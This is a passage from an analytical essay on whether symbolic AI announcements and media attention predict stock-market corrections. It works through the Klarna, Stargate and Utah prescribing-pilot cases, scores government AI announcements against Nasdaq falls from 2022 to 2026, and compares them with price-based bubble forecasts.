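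The announcement passes the first, fourth and fifth steps, although every figure came from Klarna. The comparison with 700 agents is the hardest to check because readers can't derive the 700 from the other published numbers. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 people gives each of them about 3,300 a month, or about 156 per working day. At 11 minutes each, those would take nearly 29 hours a day. Either the agents handled several chats at once, or the 11 minutes included a lot of waiting.

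In May 2025, 15 months after the claim, Klarna chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a human. Many commentators took this as an admission that the assistant had failed.

However, Klarna kept using the assistant. In November 2025 the company reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700, and had saved $60 million. Klarna's shares were trading in New York by then, which made false statements to investors riskier. But nobody outside the company had evaluated the quality of the service. The evidence suggests that the deployment was real and that Klarna had overstated its benefits. A forecaster would be wrong to score the original claim as symbolic adoption because Klarna later hired people.

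### The Stargate data-centre project

Stargate is almost the opposite case, because its backers announced a very large sum for something that didn't yet exist. On 21 January 2025, at the White House, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk, a competitor, replied that they didn't have the money.

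In the following months, people used the name Stargate for four different quantities: the original sum, the plans for particular sites, the finance secured for the first site, and the capacity in operation. The plans soon covered most of the original sum, but the secured finance and the operating capacity were far smaller.

| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | $500 billion, 10 gigawatts | January 2025 |
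| Sites chosen and capacity planned | Over $400 billion, nearly 7 gigawatts | September 2025 |
| Finance secured for the first site, in Abilene, Texas | $15 billion, 1.2 gigawatts | May 2025 |
| First phase in operation at Abilene | Just over 0.2 gigawatts | September 2025 |

Eight months after the announcement, about 2 percent of the intended capacity was in operation. The $15 billion in financing was 3 percent of the announced total, but it covered only Abilene's buildings and their power, and the chips inside cost far more. Anyone adding up Stargate's commitments could mistakenly count the same building twice, once as the developer's loan and again as the rent Oracle will pay for it.

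A low figure after eight months doesn't prove that the promise was empty. Large data centres take a year or two to build, and work at Abilene had begun before the announcement. The right comparison is with the project's own timetable. Even growth over four years would have brought capacity to about 1.7 gigawatts by September 2025, but data centre capacity doesn't grow evenly, and most of it was always going to come late. Construction has continued since, so the 2025 figures almost certainly understate the capacity running today.

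The 24-month check, in January 2027, should measure the power that Stargate's computers draw, which utilities and satellite images of cooling equipment can help verify. Money "committed" is a poor substitute because partners can delay or renegotiate if AI companies' revenue disappoints. If that happens, forecasts of adoption and revenue will have caused the gap between announcement and deployment, so the gap won't help predict those forecasts.

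### Utah's prescribing pilot

The third case is tiny, and much easier to check. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in Utah that allows an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. The company calls it the first of its kind in the United States. As Becker's Hospital Review reported that month, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and human oversight loosens in stages:

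- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions after the system has made them.
- After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

The pilot passes the first two steps of the test on its first day, because it has a named system and the state's permission. The fourth step is also simple, because the number of patients shows which stage the pilot has reached. If Nolla has treated only 80 people by the six-month check in April 2027, the AI is still only suggesting prescriptions and a doctor is approving every one, so headlines about an AI that prescribes medicine would be premature.

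The thresholds also limit what the reviews can prove. If physicians find no mistakes in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A perfect record over 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of 3 percent, and one over 500 patients with a rate of 0.6 percent. Error rates that high may be acceptable for acne creams, but the reviews would be a weak basis for letting the system prescribe riskier drugs.

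Completing the fifth and sixth steps would require Utah to publish how often physicians rejected a prescription and someone other than Nolla to examine the results. Outsiders would learn more about the system from the rejection rate than from a patient count, however large.

### Two ways to get it wrong

People who dislike publicity stunts may dismiss a system that works. Albania's Diella was already a working chatbot when the prime minister called it a minister, and the absurd title made that easy to overlook. The opposite mistake is to assume that people use a system because they have access to it. FedScoop reported that an official told an audience that more than three-quarters of large American federal agencies had each reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, but the official did not say how many of those employees opened it.

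If one of those agencies has 10,000 licences and the licence holders use generative AI as much as the average American worker in Allen's figures for November 2025, about 4,100 of them would use it for work at all, and 1,200 would use it daily. Licence holders probably use it more than average, but a count of licences would still overstate regular use several times over.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. AI was in use at 69 percent of firms, but the executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, so even firms that had deployed AI were still mostly waiting for results.

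A forecaster who dismisses every theatrical launch will classify too many announcements as empty and expect a correction too soon. Measuring deployment by counting licences causes the opposite error, because the forecaster will overestimate demand and may be surprised when customers don't renew.

### The gap as an indicator

If empty announcements become more common near the end of a boom, the gap between announcement and deployment might work as a warning. But dividing the number of new deployments by the number of new announcements would give a false warning whenever a technology took off, because deployments lag behind announcements. Suppose organisations announce 10 systems a month and deploy every one exactly a year later. If announcements double to 20 a month, the ratio falls from 100 to 50 percent, even though every system is still deployed on schedule.

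A better measure follows each group of announcements separately:

gap after 12 months = 1 − (announced systems in routine use 12 months later ÷ all systems announced in that month)

In the example, this gap stays at zero. If the organisations started making announcements for show, the gap would rise, but the researcher would find out a year late. A six-month version would be quicker, but it would count many slow, genuine projects as failures. Government projects and data centres would need a longer period than software.

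The closest thing to such a series today is the Census comparison of expected and actual AI use, and its short history is a reason for forecasters to be cautious. Businesses' use fell well short of their own expectations in late 2023, but adoption then grew faster than they expected. A forecaster who took the first gap as a sign that adoption forecasts were about to fall would have been wrong about the direction of the next two years.

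Federal inventories could provide a second data series if agencies labelled their systems consistently. Many entries have had no permanent identifier, so Brookings had to match uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists by name and agency. It could match only a little over 1,000, about half of the 2024 list. As a result, nobody can calculate what share of the 2024 pilots were in routine use a year later. Researchers could do so if every entry included an identifier, a stage of development and a monthly count of cases.

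Testing whether the gap predicts anything would take much longer. Researchers would need the same measure for several technologies, including ones that never crashed, along with prices and revenue forecasts from the same months. They could find announcements about the internet or blockchain in old press releases and company filings. Records of use are harder to recover, because few of the companies that made these announcements kept count of their users, and many no longer exist.

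## The AI boom since 2022, scored against the claim

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 started a surge of attention to AI that has lasted four years. Governments have since made many showy AI announcements, and share prices have climbed steeply, with several sharp falls. The table lists these events in order. Events in the same row happened within a few months of each other, but one did not necessarily cause another.

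| Period | Attention and announcements | Prices and forecasts | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 – Mar 2023 | ChatGPT gains an estimated 100 million users in two months; Romania's prime minister presents an AI adviser called Ion | Nasdaq closes at 11,468 on the day of ChatGPT's release | GPT-4 scores well on professional exams |
| Jul – Dec 2023 | Britain hosts an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park | Nasdaq falls 12% from 19 July to 26 October | Google releases Gemini, its answer to GPT-4 |
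| May – Sep 2024 | Ukraine's foreign ministry introduces an AI spokesperson; newspapers publish obituaries for AI hype | Nasdaq falls 13% from 10 July to 7 August | OpenAI's o1 reasons at length before answering |
| Dec 2024 – Apr 2025 | Stargate's backers appear at the White House | Nvidia falls 17% on 27 January; Nasdaq falls 24% from 16 December to 8 April | DeepSeek's R1 roughly matches o1 at low cost |
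| Jul – Sep 2025 | Researchers report that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI; Albania names Diella a minister | Nasdaq dips in August, then sets new records | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Nov – Dec 2025 | Time honours the "Architects of AI" | Fund managers say companies are investing too much | Google releases Gemini 3 |
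| Aug – Sep 2026 | AI executives warn about the technology's risks | Fund managers are very bullish; Nasdaq sets a record on 21 September | AI improves quickly at designing chips and circuit boards |
| Oct – Dec 2026 | President Trump announces an AI task force | Nasdaq peaks on 6 October, then falls at least 14.5%; OpenAI falls behind its revenue target | OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon bring out new models |

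### Scares before 2026

On 5 August 2024 the S&P 500 had its biggest fall in two years. The immediate causes were a weak American jobs report and a rise in Japanese interest rates, but many commentators saw the fall as the end of the AI boom. *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024) reported a growing sense that the bubble had begun to deflate. The bank Goldman Sachs had called generative AI "overhyped", and the venture capital firm Sequoia had warned that the AI bubble was "reaching a tipping point".

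A month later, the Los Angeles Times column *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* noted that Nvidia had lost $279 billion of market value in one day, then a record for an American company. It also cited experts who thought chatbots were getting "dumber with every iteration". Within two weeks, OpenAI released o1, which was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. Nvidia's shares were back at a record by mid-October.

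The newspaper obituaries came after prices had peaked, so they were a lagging indicator. Sequoia's warning is harder to score. David Cahn, a partner at the firm, published it on 20 June 2024, three weeks before the Nasdaq began a 13 percent fall. But the index then recovered, and by October 2026 it was 56 percent higher than on the day of the warning.

The next scare came six days after Stargate's backers unveiled their $500 billion plan at the White House on 21 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, or almost $600 billion. The cause was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model performed about as well as OpenAI's best public one and had apparently cost far less to train. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips, so expectations for Nvidia fell because expectations of what AI could do with fewer resources had risen. The Nasdaq lost only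 3 percent that day. Its much larger fall that spring came mainly from President Trump's tariffs.

In August 2025, *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA, became famous for the finding that 95 percent of company AI pilots had failed. The Nasdaq fell 1.5 percent on 19 August as the story spread, and was back at a record high on 8 September.

The report's numbers are less bleak than the headline. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. For AI tools built for a specific task, 60 percent of organisations had evaluated one, 20 percent had reached a pilot and 5 percent had put one into production with measurable results. The 95 percent includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did better,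 and nearly 40 percent of organisations reported deploying them. The sample was small and not random, and the report recommends AI agents, a field in which the group behind it develops technology. The report was useful evidence that custom projects were going slowly, but it gave little reason to think companies were about to give up on AI.

### The fall of November 2026

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq closed at a record 27,599.79 two days after the announcement. Nvidia's market value was approaching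 $6 trillion.

Share prices slipped during October and then fell sharply after the midterm elections of 3 November. On Thursday 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5 percent to 24,315, leaving it 11.9 percent below its record, and the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, its worst day since the tariff announcement of April 2025. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia lost 9.3 percent and its rival Advanced Micro Devices 17.3 percent. Shares in companies that supply power equipment to data centres also fell.

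Reporters gave three main explanations, all of which appear in Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026):

- **Politics.** The Democrats had won a sweeping victory, and investors feared limits on new data centres, which many communities oppose because of the strain on power and water. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the American capacity due in 2028.
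- **Financing.** Smaller firms that rent out AI computing power, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, depend on borrowing. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.
- **Returns.** Investors already doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the money going into it.

A later account, described in the first section, blamed high interest rates for the wider fall. Rates probably hurt the weakest borrowers, but they can't explain the timing. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from about 5.3 percent on the day of the Nasdaq's record to 4.84 percent by the close on 5 November. By the first section's arithmetic, lower yields should have raised share prices. Other economic news that Thursday was also fairly good, so the selling seems to have been about AI.

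The second wave came in the third week of November, amid the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. American shares then rebounded sharply in the last week of the month, which Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, described as their strongest week in more than a year. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) gives a close of 24,129.50 on 27 November, but the index was still heading for its worst November since 2008. Anthropic's newly listed shares had briefly traded below their offer price.

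The size of the whole fall matters for scoring. The Nasdaq was at about 23,586 on 25 November, according to Reuters' figures, so it fell at least 14.5 percent from its peak. It almost certainly fell less than 20 percent, because recovering from a 20 percent fall to its close on 27 November would have taken a gain of over 9 percent, making that week its best since 2020.

The recovery continued until 1 December, when the Nasdaq closed at 24,800.05, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). By 4 December it had fallen to 24,186.78, 12.4 percent below the record. The trigger this time was OpenAI's revenue, which Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put at about $50 billion a year, unchanged in two months and nearly 20 percent below the company's fourth-quarter target. The losses were again concentrated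 in AI stocks. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that more shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling that day, even as the index dropped.

Nobody in these reports blamed too much press coverage or mentioned the task force. Attention may still have contributed indirectly, because data centres became an election issue only after people had heard a lot about them. But that mechanism differs from investors running out of new buyers, and a forecaster trying to anticipate it would have followed opinion polls and local planning disputes.

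### What fund managers thought

Bank of America's monthly survey of professional investors records expectations better than newspaper stories do. In November 2026 it questioned 169 investors who manage $461 billion. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that the share of managers holding more technology stocks than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October. A record 38 percent thought companies were investing too much, and 52 percent expected at least one of the giant data-centre operators to cut its spending within six months.

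*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that the managers' cash had fallen to 3.6 percent of their assets and that only 3 percent of them predicted a recession. The managers worried mostly about how companies were paying for AI, and named the bonds of data-centre operators as the most likely source of a credit crisis.

The bank collected these numbers between 6 and 12 November, according to 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial website. The first plunge had already happened on 5 November, so the drop in technology holdings was at best a coincident indicator, not a warning.

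Worry about overinvestment preceded the fall by almost a year. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 a net 20 percent of managers thought companies were investing too much, the first net positive result in two decades. By February 2026 the figure was about 35 percent, then a record, although Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026) also found investors more bullish than at any time since June 2021. An investor who sold when the first of these surveys came out, on 18 November 2025, missed a 23 percent rise in the Nasdaq. Even after the crash, on 4 December 2026, the index was 8 percent above the level at which that investor had sold.

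Extreme optimism appeared closer to the peak. Jones (2026) reported that in August 2026, seven weeks before the peak, managers' holdings of shares were the highest since November 2021 and their cash was down to 3.5 percent. Contrarian investors treat such readings as a reason to sell, and here they would have been right. One success is weak evidence for the indicator, but it is easier to test than media spikes because the bank has asked many of the same questions for over twenty years, and anyone with the data could count the false alarms.

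### Counting hits and false alarms

It is too late to choose a rule without knowing about the fall, so it is safer to try several. In each version below, the signal is a national government's announcement of a new AI role, body or project that made news abroad. The yardstick is the Nasdaq, and a fall dates from its peak, as in the first section. The versions differ in what counts as a success:

1. The Nasdaq falls at least 10 percent from a peak within 24 months of the announcement.
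2. It falls at least 20 percent from a peak within 12 months.
3. It is lower 12 months after the announcement than on the day.

| Announcement | 10% fall, 24 months | 20% fall, 12 months | Nasdaq after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania's AI adviser, 1 March 2023 | Yes | No | +43% |
| Bletchley Park summit, 1 November 2023 | Yes | No | +40% |
| Ukraine's AI spokesperson, 1 May 2024 | Yes | Yes | +13% |
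| Stargate, 21 January 2025 | Yes | No (five weeks late) | +18% |
| Albania's virtual minister, 11 September 2025 | Yes | No | About +19% |
| Trump's task force, 4 October 2026 | Yes | Undecided | Undecided; down 12% after two months |

The claim scores six out of six under the first rule, one out of five under the second and none out of five under the third. With a threshold of 50 percent, no announcement has counted as a success so far, although the windows for the last three are still open.

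The perfect score is worthless because a warning on any date in this period would have earned it. The Nasdaq has fallen by 10 percent or more at least four times since ChatGPT's release, from peaks in July 2023, July 2024, December 2024 and October 2026, and consecutive peaks were always less than 22 months apart. Every day from ChatGPT's release to the October 2026 record was therefore followed by a "correction" within the window. This leaves no quiet cases in the scoring table, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

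The second rule is a fairer test because an announcement can fail it. Only dates in the year before the December 2024 peak pass, so a randomly chosen day would pass about 35 percent of the time. One of the five announcements, or 20 percent, passed. Five cases are far too few to conclude that announcements predict worse than random dates, but there is no sign that they predict better.

The Stargate announcement narrowly fails this rule because it came after the Nasdaq's record in December. Someone who sold on the day of the announcement and bought back at the April low would still have avoided a 23 percent loss.

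The task force deserves a closer look because its timing was almost perfect, two days before the peak. Most people would have been impressed by any announcement in the month before one. If six announcements fall on random dates in a period of 46 months with four peaks, the chance that at least one lands in the month before a peak is

1 − (1 − 4/46)^6 = 0.42

Such a coincidence is quite likely, though one within two days is much less likely. The task force is also a doubtful example of symbolic adoption, because it coordinates policy and the government did not claim that it would use AI. A strict count would include only Romania's adviser, Ukraine's spokesperson and Albania's minister, and would leave out the task force, the case that best supports the claim.

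Scoring the announcements against individual stocks can make the claim hold. CoreWeave and Nebius each lost at least half their value between 6 October and 5 November, so the task force counts as a success even at the 50 percent threshold. Shares in Oracle, one of Stargate's partners, nearly doubled between the White House event and September 2025, but by 4 December 2026 they were at their lowest in more than three years, so Stargate counts as a success too. Both choices of stock rely on hindsight, though.

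Attention spikes without a political announcement predict corrections no better. Time's cover of 11 December 2025 came ten months before the peak. An investor who sold that day missed a 17 percent gain, and on 4 December 2026 the Nasdaq was still 2.5 percent higher than on the day of the cover. Searches for "AI bubble" peaked in early November 2025, but the 2026 record was 15 percent above the autumn 2025 high.

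In mid-September 2026, warnings by AI executives set off a brief sell-off in technology shares. The Nasdaq still gained 0.7 percent that week and reached a record on Monday 21 September (The Brussels Times, *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street*, 2026). The warnings appeared to have been a poor signal that day, but by 5 November they appeared to have been a good one.

### A forecast that ignores attention

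A media spike is useful for predicting a correction only if it improves on forecasts made from prices alone. The best benchmark for those forecasts is *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You. The paper examines American industries from 1926 to 2014 and identifies 40 episodes in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, or 53 percent, the shares then fell by at least 40 percent within the next two years, which the paper defines as a crash.

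The chance of a crash increased with the size of the earlier rise, from about 20 percent when an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to about 80 percent at 150 points. Yet average returns after the 40 episodes were not unusually low, because many of the industries that escaped a crash kept rising. Even when a crash did come, prices typically rose further first. Greenwood and colleagues found that volatility, sales of new shares and an accelerating price helped distinguish the episodes that ended in a crash from those that didn't.

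The Nasdaq as a whole did not meet the condition in October 2026. It had risen 52 percent in two years, 16 percentage points more than the S&P 500. Chipmakers are more likely to have met it. Some makers of memory chips were worth around $1 trillion each by June 2026, several times their value two years earlier. If chipmakers as a group met the condition, a forecaster could have put the chance of a crash at about one in two without using media coverage.

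A media spike should change that estimate only if spikes are more common before crashes than before other outcomes. The new odds are the old odds divided by the noise-to-signal ratio, according to the formula in the first section.

A 50 percent prior means odds of 1 to 1. If spikes are twice as likely before a crash as otherwise, the ratio is 0.5, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability rises to 67 percent. If spikes are equally likely either way, the probability stays at 50 percent.

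The second case may well be closer to the truth for industries that have doubled, since nearly all of them will have been in the news. Suppose newspapers heavily covered 18 of the 21 industries that crashed and 16 of the 19 that didn't. The noise-to-signal ratio would be (16/19) ÷ (18/21) = 0.98, so heavy coverage would hardly change the probability of a crash. A researcher could use newspaper archives to replace these invented figures with real ones, at least for the episodes since the 1920s that the press covered widely.

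Another easy mistake is to count every odd event as independent evidence. An AI minister, a magazine cover and a presidential task force all come from the same boom, and journalists and politicians copy one another, so together these events may provide little more evidence than a single signal. Treating five such events as independent, each twice as likely before a crash as otherwise, would raise a 50 percent prior to 32/33, or 97 percent.

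### Prices fell while the models improved

The three kinds of correction clearly did not happen together in late 2026. Asset prices fell enough to meet the 10 percent threshold for a correction, and some AI shares crashed. Revenue forecasts had started to slip, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's shortfall of almost 20 percent concerns one company's internal target, and it is smaller than the 25 percent cut suggested in the first section as a threshold for analysts' forecasts. Meanwhile, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. The fund managers' expectation of spending cuts and the UBS estimate of capacity at risk are more worrying for suppliers because they concern future orders.

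Beliefs about what AI can do were still rising, at least among people close to the technology. Cahn (2026), who wrote Sequoia's warning in 2024, argued on 30 November in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that the foundations of AI had never been stronger. Cahn wrote that over the previous six months AI had become good at hardware engineering, could design chips and circuit boards, and was doing battery research at a doctoral level. Cahn also reported that some companies that build on AI models found their products improved as soon as they switched to the newest one.

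Companies kept introducing new models during the sell-off, too. Nvidia unveiled Nemotron 4 and Amazon released Ergo at the start of December. The muted response to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 added to the worries about revenue. A better model can still get a muted response if customers already have good alternatives, or if the previous version could already do the work they need.

Cahn invests in AI start-ups and so has a reason to praise their products. But in the same essay Cahn predicts that the steep fall in the stock market is "probably just the beginning", which would not help sell them. Cahn argues that investors had confused AI with spending on data centres. Money can be wasted on data centres even if AI works, just as British railways carried passengers long after their early shareholders had lost a fortune.

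Lower prices could still slow the technology down. Cahn points out that most AI start-ups employ few people and spend almost all their money on computing power, so they can't survive a shortage of funds by laying off staff, as many software companies did in 2022. They will have to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt. The large data-centre operators have more financial leeway. The 52 percent of fund managers who expected at least one of these operators to announce a cut in spending will have been wrong if none does so by the middle of May 2027.
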